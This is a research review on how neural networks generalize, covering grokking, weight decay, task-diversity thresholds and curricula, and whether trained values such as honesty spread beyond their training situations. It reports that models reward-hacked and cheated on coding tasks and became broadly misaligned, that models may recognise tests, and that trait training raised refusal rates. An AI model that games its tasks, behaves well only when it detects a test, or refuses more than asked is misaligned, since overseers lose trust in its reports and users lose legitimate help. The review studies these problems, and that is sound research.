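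### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues said the biggest limitation of their explanation was that grokking can also happen without weight decay. They suggested that ordinary training has some other, weaker tendency towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. Later work found that in some experiments weight decay had also been compensating for a rounding error.

Computers usually store a network's numbers with about seven significant digits. Let *m* be the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others combined. Softmax gives the right answer the probability

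1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ).

Once *m* passes about 16.6, *e*⁻ᵐ is so small that 1 + *e*⁻ᵐ rounds to 1. The computed loss and the gradient for the right answer are then both zero.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed that this error can stop grokking. A network without weight decay keeps raising its logits after it has memorized the data. The rounding error can then halt its learning, sometimes after it has begun to generalize. They replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly and avoids the error. Networks then grokked without weight decay while their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking doesn't require a shrinking norm.

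Prieto and colleagues also proposed a reason for the delay. After a network gets all its training examples right, most of each update just scales up the logits, which reduces the loss without changing any answers. They wrote an optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) that removes this part of the update, and networks trained with it generalized quickly, without a long period of memorization first.

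*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps softmax and corrects the gradient calculation. The gradient for the right answer is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ) − 1, which is mathematically equal to −*e*⁻ᵐ/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ). The second form still works when the denominator rounds to 1, because the small numerator does not round to zero.

On one task without weight decay, *a*² + *b*² modulo 97, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 61% with the standard calculation, then fell to 23% when the calculation hit the rounding limit. With the corrected calculation, accuracy reached 85%. Adding weight decay to the corrected version brought it to 100%. Weight decay may therefore do more than prevent the error, though the two experiments also differed in another setting. Barron and colleagues say that margins this extreme are uncommon in large-scale training, so the error probably matters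 less for language models than for these small networks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the weight norm causes grokking or only accompanies it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared two networks with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output. One network took about seven times as long to grok as the other, but both grokked at almost the same norm. This seemed to suggest that a network's weight norm has to fall below some threshold before it groks, though the comparison used a single run of each.

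Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the idea by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed. The networks grokked at every norm tested, so the researchers found no threshold. The time to grok was roughly proportional to *e*^(7.5*ρ*), where *ρ* is the norm divided by the value at which the network would normally grok. Holding the norm 10% above that value therefore about doubled the time. A network that seems unable to grok at a high norm may need more time than the experiment allows.

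The relationship changed when the network had normalization layers, which rescale its internal activity to a standard size. With these layers, some weights can grow or shrink with little effect on the output, so the total norm is a weaker indicator of what the network computes. Large language models generally have normalization layers, which is one reason to be cautious about applying these results to them.

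Other ways of reaching the general algorithm may be faster than weight decay. *NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a small second network to adjust the main network's updates. The main network did not train on 2% of the training data, and the second network learned which adjustments improved performance on that held-out portion. On simple operations, the main network generalized up to three times as fast as with ordinary training. It also learned a five-number problem, *ac* + *bd* − *e* modulo 7, in about 1,900 steps, while ordinary training had learned nothing after a million. A version for values would need held-out situations that differ in kind from the rest of the training data, and a reliable judgement of the right behaviour in each.

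### When the penalty is too strong

Weight decay helps only within a certain range. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the table and seven penalty strengths:

| Strength of weight decay | Result in three runs |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | All memorized, none grokked |
| 0.00005 | One grokked, after 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | All grokked, after 220,000 steps on average |
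| 0.0005 | All grokked, after about 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | All grokked, after about 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 or 0.005 | None could even memorize the training pairs |

Doubling the best setting was enough to prevent learning altogether. *NeuralGrok* describes a similar failure in transformers, which learned nothing when weight decay was ten times the researchers' usual setting. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) explains this with three ranges of penalty strength. A weak penalty shrinks the weights too slowly to matter in the available time, a medium one produces grokking, and a strong one prevents learning from the start.

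The right range of weight decay also differs between networks. Manir and Rupa trained one-layer transformers with a different optimizer, and these did best at a strength of 5, which is 5,000 times the best value for the other networks. The activation function that did best at one strength did worst at another. A developer could not expect a value from one of these experiments to work on a different model.

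Grokking also depends on the task and how it is presented. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attributed the delay in generalization to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the weight norm. Prieto and colleagues eliminated the delay in modular addition by giving each number a short binary code, which made the pairs harder to memorize.

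The penalty can also suppress the very feature that a network ought to learn. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a core feature that always reveals the right label but is faint, with size *ε*, and many noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model quickly fits the training data using accidental patterns in the noise and learns the core feature slowly. It can therefore grok without any weight decay. With weight decay, the core feature's final contribution to the answer is

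max(0, 1 − *λ*/(*εq*)),

where 1 is ideal and *q* is roughly the share of the variation in the training labels that the noise features can't fit.

One set of experiments used 400 examples and 360 noise features, so *q* is about 0.1. With *λ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.1, the contribution is 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9, and the model learns the core feature almost completely. If the feature is ten times fainter, the contribution is 1 − 0.001/0.001 = 0, and the model never learns it. The feature is just as reliable, but using it now takes larger weights than the penalty allows.

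### From memorized answers to narrow values

The efficiency argument doesn't carry over directly to values. In grokking, the general algorithm competes with memorization, which needs larger weights with each additional example. With values, the main worry is that the model learns a context-bound rule such as "be honest in chats". This rule already covers every chat, so training on a million more chats doesn't require larger weights. General honesty therefore need not become the more efficient solution, however large the dataset grows.

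Grokking experiments also use an easier test. A network that has only memorized its training pairs fails on unseen pairs from the same table, but a model that is honest only in chats would pass a test on unseen chats.

Training on more kinds of situation might raise the total penalty for narrow rules, even though training on more examples of the same kind doesn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule for one kind of situation carries a penalty of 10 units and general honesty carries one of 35. If training covers only chats, the narrow rule has the lower penalty. If it also covers agents, reports and negotiations, and the model needs a separate rule for each, the four rules carry a total penalty of 40 units, which is more than general honesty's. In this picture, weight decay can favor general honesty only once the training data are varied enough.

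The picture is too simple, because a model could also find one rule that covers the four kinds and nothing else. Varma and colleagues point out that their theory relies on modular arithmetic having two separate groups of circuits, one memorizing and one general, with none in between. In realistic settings they expect many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. Honesty could similarly hold in some new situations and not others, without any sudden jump. Gatmiry and colleagues also showed with sorting models that a simpler solution need not generalize further.

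### Why broad misalignment can be cheaper than narrow

Fine-tuning also differs from grokking because it starts from a model that has already learned much about people and their characters. If the model already represents a broad trait, strengthening that trait might take only a small change to the weights. A narrow rule might take a larger change, because the model must both produce the new behaviour and restrict it to certain situations.

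We can examine this by studying emergent misalignment, because a model that behaved badly only on the trained topic would also fit the training data.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) forced a model into this kind of narrow solution and compared it with the general one. They measured the training loss that each solution reached at a given weight norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and how stable each solution was. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work as finding that general misalignment was much easier to learn than narrow misalignment on these measures.

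For a model that learns to give harmful financial advice, this would mean that becoming broadly harmful requires smaller weights than becoming harmful only about money. This may be because training can strengthen a careless or malicious character that the model already learned in pretraining. Anthropic's researchers found components for many kinds of harmful request in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which shows that models can represent something this broad. The efficiency comparison fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since it measures how large the weights need to be and not what the solution consists of.

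Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the general solution without forcing the model. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. A schedule that led to a narrow solution should have produced a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better on other topics, and no schedule clearly did. Across their models and datasets, misalignment on other topics usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. This fits the idea that the general solution is the easy one to find, though they tried a limited set of schedules and others might still lead to a narrow one.

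The spread may have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most upvoted ones, though to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers presumably don't teach a model to be malicious, so some of the misalignment may come from forgetting, where new training partly overwrites the model's earlier safety training. In that case, broad misbehaviour is easy to produce because the good behaviour was fragile, and the model doesn't need to learn a broad bad trait.

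Forgetting can't easily explain everything, since the original insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. But the models' earlier behavior seems to matter. In the larger comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to the same questions that the pretrained model had answered more harmfully, with an average correlation of about 0.3.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that misalignment spread much further from narrow tasks the model had already learned well than from tasks it performed poorly. Using artificial data from five domains, the researchers measured how accurately an aligned model performed each task, then trained it on misaligned answers in one domain. One possible reason for the result is that a well-learned task relies on components that other tasks share, so changing them affects all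 of those tasks. If the same is true of good behaviour, honesty training might spread further when it uses situations the model can already interpret correctly.

Minor features of the data can distort these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. Comparisons between general and narrow solutions, especially of their stability, could be sensitive to such features too.

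### What weight decay might do for values

If broad traits require smaller weights than narrow ones, weight decay should make them more likely, whether they are good or bad, because the penalty depends only on the size of the weights. It would favour broad malice over malice confined to code, and it might also favour broad honesty over honesty confined to chats. Whether the trait is good or bad depends on the training data and on what the model learned before.

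Several traits that look good may also fit the same data. Chats in which an assistant truthfully answers ordinary questions could teach a model to be honest, to please the user, or to sound like a careful expert. All three traits are broad, and they might produce identical behaviour in training. Weight decay would favour the one that needs the smallest change to the weights, which could easily be pleasing the user. Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler ones, raises a similar question about which values simplification would produce.

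Strong pressure toward small weights could also make a value too crude. Distinguishing fiction from a false report presumably requires some additional weight. The rules "never write anything false" and "write whatever the user wants" might both need smaller weights, but both are wrong in some situations. Addition also has a kind of exception, carrying, but its training data contain plenty of carries, so the loss rises if the network doesn't learn to carry. In value training, the difficult cases may be so rare that getting them wrong barely affects the loss.

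The faint core feature in Gning and Dohmatob's model suggests a further risk. Whether somebody will end up deceived may be a weaker signal inside a language model than whether a conversation is polite. If so, a strong penalty could suppress the morally relevant feature and leave the language model relying on polite wording. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested already followed surface features more often than values, although those tests did not involve fine-tuning.

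The case for using weight decay to broaden values is therefore indirect, because it combines experiments on arithmetic with evidence about how easily bad behaviour spreads. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model on the same examples of honesty with different amounts of weight decay, then compare how honest they are when they act as agents, when they go by other names, and when the truth is unwelcome. All the copies would have to fit the training examples equally well. Otherwise, strong weight decay might appear to change how honesty generalizes when it had only prevented the model from learning honesty.

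Such a test would also need to specify what the weights decay toward. Decay toward zero could erode a pretrained model's knowledge along with any narrow rules. The alternative is decay toward the pretrained weights, which penalizes the size of the change from fine-tuning. Power and colleagues tried a similar method on small networks, with decay toward the random starting weights, and found it effective, though less so than decay toward zero. Decay toward the pretrained weights would favour whichever traits the model could adopt with the least change, so the result would depend heavily on which characters and habits it had already learned.

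## Data diversity, and varying the situations in which values are trained

Weight decay can favour one broad trait over many narrow rules only if the training data are so varied that fitting them with narrow rules would take many. Varied data can also help without any penalty on the weights, because each new kind of example contradicts some of the shortcuts that fitted the earlier data. More examples of a familiar kind help much less, so to measure the effect of diversity, researchers have to vary it while holding the amount of data fixed.

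### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this for in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Their tasks were linear regression problems. In a one-number version, the prompt might contain the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10) followed by the number 3, and the right answer would be 15 because the hidden multiplier is 5. The actual experiments used inputs of eight numbers with eight hidden multipliers, added random noise to the answers, and included up to 16 examples in a prompt.

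Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random, each with its own multipliers. They built every training prompt from these tasks, with fresh inputs each time. A model could then succeed in two ways. It could store the training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. For a single multiplier, this estimate is

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *pᵢwᵢ*, with *pᵢ* proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(*yⱼ* − *wᵢxⱼ*)² / 2*σ*²),

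where the *wᵢ* are the stored multipliers, the (*xⱼ*, *yⱼ*) are the examples and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Or the model could ignore the stored tasks and calculate the multiplier from the examples, using a standard method called ridge regression:

*ŵ* = Σⱼ *xⱼyⱼ* / (Σⱼ *xⱼ*² + *σ*²).

Suppose training covered only the multipliers 1 and 3, *σ*² is 0.25, and the new task's multiplier is 5. After the example (1, 5), the memorizing method puts almost all its weight on 3, the nearest stored value, and more examples cannot raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 4 after the first example, 4.76 after (2, 10), and 4.91 after (3, 15).

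With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing method, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their answers moved towards those of ridge regression, and with tens of thousands of tasks they solved new tasks about as well as possible from the examples given.

Raventós and colleagues then kept the tasks the same and trained on more prompts for each. The extra training led to more memorizing when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but with 32,768 or more it made the models better at tasks they had never seen. The researchers call the point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks a task-diversity threshold. At the threshold, a standard training run of 128 million prompts contained several thousand for each task, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorize.

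Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network trained on 32,768 tasks might just be storing them imprecisely, with the blur helping it on tasks in between. They built a memorizing method with blurred tasks and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new ones. The transformers still did better.

The memorizing method has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so the models that generalized had a higher loss on them. A developer who compared the two kinds of model only on those tasks would have picked the one that memorized.

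### What moves the threshold

The threshold doubled each time the number of multipliers doubled, from roughly 16,000 tasks with 8 multipliers to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, while the volume of the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. If situations that test honesty worked the same way, a developer would need many kinds of them, but far fewer than all of them.

Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, though it also made the models less accurate. In the theory of Varma and colleagues, the critical dataset size for grokking doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. A likely reason for the difference is that both solutions in modular addition fit the training data perfectly, so only the size of their weights matters. In regression, the memorizing solution has a lower training loss, and stronger weight decay can outweigh that advantage.

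Larger networks had a higher threshold, up to a point. A small transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or widening its internal vectors raised it. Widening the larger transformer made no further difference. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise found that widening the MLP layers increased memorization. A larger network can store more special cases, so a big language model may need more varied training than a small one to learn the same general rule.

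Researchers disagree about whether the threshold is permanent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the threshold as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. The memorizing solution fits better, and this advantage accumulates during training. But it also becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, so the model takes disproportionately longer to adopt it. If so, a model above the threshold might still memorize after enough training. But when Raventós and colleagues trained their small models four times as long, the threshold didn't move.

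Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds. Their models predicted the next symbol in sequences from Markov chains, in which the odds of each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. A model can generalize by using what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, or memorize by recognising which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's odds.

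Below the first threshold, the memorizing circuit formed before the general one could take over. Above it, the general circuit formed first, after a training time that didn't depend on the number of chains. But between the two thresholds, the model later went back to memorizing. The time it spent generalizing grew as the number of chains approached the second threshold, becoming about four times as long whenever the remaining distance halved. Gibson and colleagues think that above the second threshold the network can't reliably store any of the chains, so it keeps the general solution indefinitely.

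Below the threshold, the small regression models also reversed, first approaching ridge regression and then moving away from it. Doubling the number of tasks delayed the turning point by only about 40%. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Its loss on new tasks also rises during training when there are few tasks, and falls steadily when there are many. A developer who tests a model once, partway through training, could see it generalize and not know that training on more of the same data would undo this.

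### More tasks, or more different tasks

A training set could contain ten thousand tasks that are all nearly the same. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how different the tasks were. Each task was a regression with ten coefficients, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained models only on tasks whose directions were within a certain angle of a chosen one, like the part of a globe within some distance of the North Pole, and tested them on all the other directions.

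When the angle was below about 120 degrees, models solved new tasks from the training region and did worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Noise in the answers moved the transition to about 135 degrees. A perfect version of the memorizing method would have failed outside the region at any angle, because it gives no weight to tasks that were not in the training data.

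Models did equally well everywhere only when the training region covered most of the sphere. In ten dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so the region within 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere. A 90-degree region covers half, which was not enough. Partial generalization began at about 45 degrees, where the region covers less than 1%.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on different combinations of angle and number of tasks, from 4 tasks to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks did badly on any new task. Those trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks of the same sort but failed on different ones. Models solved tasks across the whole range only when their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

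Given only a few examples, the specialized models were more accurate on tasks from the training region than ordinary least squares, a general method close to ridge regression, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Similarly, a model that learned a rule specific to ordinary chats might score better in chats than one that applied a general principle, and chats are what developers measure most often.

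### Transfer between related tasks

Diversity can also help when the extra examples come from a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, writing the digits in reverse order. Trained on addition alone, the models failed on longer sums. When the researchers mixed in subtraction with numbers of up to 32 digits, the models could often add 32-digit numbers too. Adding each column without carrying, or marking where the carries occur, also worked as the second task.

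The second task had to be related. When it looked like addition but required only copying the first number, addition did not improve, even though the models had practised on long inputs. Cai and colleagues also found transfer between related tasks outside arithmetic. Learning to trace a search through large mazes helped models find the shortest path in mazes larger than those they had trained on for that task, and the reverse was also true. This transfer coincided with the models using the same attention heads for both tasks, which suggests that they were extending one mechanism to both.

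Training on both tasks worked best when neither task's inputs were more than twice as long as the other's. Cai and colleagues think that with a bigger difference, the model learns that each task has its own range of lengths. The results also varied with the starting weights and fluctuated during training, as in earlier experiments on addition.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code had a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took copies of a 360-million-parameter language model from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on addition and mazes. Later copies could handle longer inputs, even though the model could do almost no addition in this format before fine-tuning. Pretraining may therefore already supply some of the diversity that a trained value needs.

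For values, this suggests training related kinds of honesty in different settings. A model might practise admitting uncertainty only in chats, but reporting failures in both chats and long tasks. If both kinds of honesty rely on the same mechanism, the model could learn to admit uncertainty in long tasks too. Training an unrelated good habit, such as tidy formatting, in both settings would probably not help. The limit on lengths also suggests that training only on ordinary chats and extreme emergencies is risky, since a model could learn separate behaviour for each.

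### Which features to vary

Training data needs to vary both morally irrelevant features, such as the assistant's name or the language of the request, and relevant ones, such as whether someone will end up deceived. The first kind of variation teaches a model what to ignore, and the second teaches it where the right behaviour changes. If a developer varies the names and formats but every example contains a harmful request, a model can fit the data by refusing everything. Irpan and colleagues had this problem with consistency training, where the target response to every jailbreak was a refusal.

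Varying each feature is not enough if the features vary together. Suppose a dataset contains both chats and agent tasks, and both welcome and unwelcome truths, but the unwelcome truths all come up in chats. The model sees every value of each feature but never sees an agent telling an unwelcome truth. The examples in the Deep Value Benchmark had the same problem.

A developer who knows which features to separate can do it with few situations. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen situations are enough to include all four combinations of every pair of features. If honesty is the right behaviour in all six and the model learns to be honest in all six, it can't have learned a rule of the form "honest except when these two things are true". A thousand everyday chats could leave many such rules possible. But somebody has to think of the features first. Collecting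 varied situations from real life is less efficient, but it can vary features that nobody has listed.

### Adding tools that the model never needs

Anthropic tried varying some irrelevant features directly. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company's reinforcement learning for harmlessness had covered many topics, but in much the same form. A user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, usually with a short system prompt (the instructions a developer or company places before a conversation) or none at all.

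The researchers left the users' messages unchanged, but added definitions of software tools the model could call and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools weren't useful for any of the requests, and every conversation included a human. The model therefore practised refusing in prompts that looked more like an agent's, but it never acted as an agent.

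*Teaching Claude Why* then describes training an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 on different mixtures of the plain and altered environments and tracking its behaviour on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The model improved faster when the mixture included the altered environments. The results section's description of the gain as small but significant is safer than the introduction's claim that this training "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment.

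Even a small gain is interesting, because the requests and the right answers had not changed. It supports the idea that part of the model's good behaviour depended on prompts looking like chats. But the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The system prompts also added some relevant variation, since a model that reads a false justification for helping has to judge whether the justification is any good.

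Kutasov and colleagues also found that the kind of data could matter more than the amount. A small set of chats giving advice on ethical dilemmas did as much as a far larger set resembling the test. Varied safety training also seems to help against other problems. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Diverse safety training was one of three measures that worked against this.

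### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

OpenAI published a larger test in June 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about what could go wrong, and 12 domains, such as health, law, education and engineering. A language model wrote conversations for combinations of a trait and a domain, along with criteria for scoring the response.

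The researchers asked for difficult cases in which neither plain helpfulness nor a refusal would be enough. In one about truthfulness, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim. In another, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, while most of them are busy. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

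One model's reinforcement learning data was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model trained only on the standard mixture, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing power. On new conversations of the trained type, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the other model scored 0.607.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then used 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, with different kinds of task and grading methods. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, significantly so on 30, and significantly worse on 3. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model also improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the new training had not specifically rewarded good behaviour with tools.

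A second model received beneficial-trait training only in health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, against 0.136 for the baseline. A third model had no health or science conversations in its 5% but still improved on health evaluations.

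These results are among the best evidence that a good trait can spread as emergent misalignment does. They are weaker evidence that diverse training data helps, because training in one domain already produced broad gains. The health conversations may have strengthened a careful, honest character that the model had learned in pretraining, which would fit the idea that broad traits can be easy to learn. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared training on all the domains, on all except health and science, and on health alone. These comparisons show that good behaviour can transfer from one domain to another, but not how much each additional domain helps.

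Varied situations help a model learn a value only if the reward in those situations depends on the value. Another model was trained on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with trait-based rewards improved significantly on seven.

Part of the change was greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals can't explain most of the improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. But the extra refusals may mean that the model learned something broader than the intended traits.

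The good behaviour also held up better under hostile instructions. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trained model still responded to the role it was given.

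### A replication with open models

Outsiders could not check this directly because OpenAI did not release its training data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) therefore made their own training data and posted a replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, on 7 December 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, for 100 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, for a total of about 51,000 responses over the whole run.

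The main results held for this model. It improved on the traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks, and was harder to push into bad behaviour by assigning it a hostile role. But the effect was much weaker in the other models tested, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest two main reasons. Their artificial conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and the newer models may have had less room to improve. Either would mean the method works only under certain conditions. The spread of a trait may also depend on how a particular model already represents it. Since GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI too, the strong results so far are all from one company's models, but the replication shows that the effect doesn't require OpenAI's private data.

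### Broadening the training set, and the problem of artificial scenarios

The alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued for broadening the alignment training set. Varied training data are one of the most dependable ways to make neural networks generalize, and values are not an obvious exception. Developers mostly train good behaviour on requests that people make today. The decisions that matter most may be quite different, such as whether an agent should evade a restriction that blocks its task, or what it should do if it gains access to a system it was never meant to control. If training covered such decisions, a model would not have to generalize as far when it faced a real one.

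The objection is that developers have to invent these situations, because a model can't practise on real opportunities to take over a company's servers. A language model usually writes the simulated situations, and the model being trained may then learn to recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 perhaps did.

Every scenario in such a dataset is invented, however much the developer varies the company, the temptation and the language of the emails. The rule "behave well when the situation looks invented" fits all of them, so adding scenarios doesn't exclude it. More realistic scenarios help only if the model can't tell them from real situations, and that gets harder to achieve as models improve.

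A better approach is to also reward the value in real situations. Most real conversations contain no chance to seize power, but many contain a chance to flatter, exaggerate or hide a mistake. If training rewards honesty in these as well as in invented emergencies, a rule of being honest only in artificial situations no longer fits the data. A more complicated rule that requires honesty in small real matters and large invented ones, but not in large real ones, would still fit. Herd's proposal can't supply large real cases, but it can supply cases between small and large, which should make a model less likely to learn separate rules for the two.

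OpenAI's results are somewhat reassuring on this point, because training on invented trait conversations also improved scores on material from real use of its products. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used such material, with private details protected, and the trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. Its average gain over the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, which was smaller than the average for all 53. Recognising tests may have contributed to the larger average gain on the others, but the real material could equally have tested different things or left less room to improve.

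### Whether values have a threshold

If values behaved like regression, a model would learn the value itself only if its training data covered more than some threshold number of kinds of situation. Otherwise it would learn a separate rule for each kind. More training would then help above the threshold but hurt below it, where a million extra chats about honesty could make the model's honesty more specific to chats.

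The transition may not be so clean. A pretrained language model already has some idea of honesty, and training in a single domain may be enough to strengthen it, as the health experiment suggests. Realistic settings also probably offer many intermediate solutions, as Varma and colleagues cautioned about grokking. And there may be no single threshold for good behaviour as a whole. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107, although one common factor accounted for 28% of the variation.

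A researcher could look for a threshold by copying the design of Raventós and colleagues. The researcher would train copies of one model to be honest, each in a different number of kinds of situation, say 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, but with the same total number of examples. The kinds would differ in the model's role, the topic, the stakes, who benefits from a lie, and whether a false statement would deceive anyone. The researcher would then test every copy on kinds of situation that none of them had trained on.

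If honesty rose gradually with the number of kinds of training examples, that would show that diversity helps, but not that there is a threshold. To test for a threshold, the researcher would repeat the whole series with four times as many examples of each kind. If the extra examples made the copies trained on few kinds less honest in new situations and the copies trained on many kinds more honest, the threshold would be the number of kinds at which the effect reversed.

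A thousand kinds of medical chat are still similar to one another, so the researcher would also need to follow the design of Goddard and colleagues and use sets with the same number of kinds spread over a wider or narrower range. A model between the two thresholds of Gibson and colleagues generalizes only for a while, so the researcher would have to test each copy repeatedly during training and continue well past the point where it first did well.

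The test situations would have to distinguish honesty from behaviour that resembles it. In some, the behaviour learned in the most similar training situation should differ from what honesty requires. For example, an agent's report might resemble a piece of fiction from the training data, but a client will rely on it. In others, a false sentence should be harmless, such as a liar's dialogue in a novel, so that a model that refuses to write anything untrue isn't mistaken for an honest one. Some of the test situations should come from real use.

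The results of this experiment would also be harder to interpret than those for regression. Raventós and colleagues could calculate exactly how a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would answer every prompt, and see which one the model resembled. For honesty, people would have to write down both answers in advance. Where they disagreed about the honest answer, they could not tell which side of the threshold a model was on.

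## Curricula, and teaching principles before behaviour

After choosing the training situations, a developer has to decide what order to present them in. This order, called the curriculum, can affect how fast a model learns and therefore the cost of training. Training on the same examples in a different order can also lead a network to a different solution, which gives different answers on new inputs.

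### How order can change the solution

When many solutions fit the training data, the order of the examples helps determine which one a model learns. Each update starts from the weights produced by earlier updates, so early examples influence which solution training reaches first. Training more or less stops there, because the loss is already close to zero and the remaining examples change the weights little. If only one solution fitted the data, almost any order would eventually lead to it.

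The effect can be largest on inputs unlike any in the training data, because no training example corrects the network there. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies tasks in which part of the input range never appears in training, and notes that different algorithms produce different solutions on that part. In work by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, the order of the examples also affected how well models added long numbers, but those orders were random. A curriculum is an order chosen to lead to the general solution.

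### Parity with the easy examples first

The clearest proof that order matters concerns a version of parity with inputs of fixed length. Each input is a list of, say, 100 numbers, each 1 or −1. The answer is the product of five of them, and the network has to discover which five.

On random inputs, where about half of the numbers are −1, no single position gives any information about the answer. Whatever the number at position 3 is, the product is as likely to be 1 as −1, so training by small corrections has almost nothing to learn from. An input with a single −1 is much more useful, because the answer is −1 if that position is one of the five and 1 if it isn't.

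Inputs with a few −1s give the same kind of information less directly. Let *μ* be the average of the numbers at each position and *k* the number of positions that count. The covariance between a position and the answer, which measures how much they vary together, is

*μ*ᵏ⁻¹ − *μ*ᵏ⁺¹

for a position that counts and 0 for any other. On random inputs *μ* is 0, so the two kinds of position look alike. With *μ* = 0.98, which means one −1 per hundred numbers on average, and *k* = 5, the covariance is about 0.037 for the positions that count. That is small, but training can build on it.

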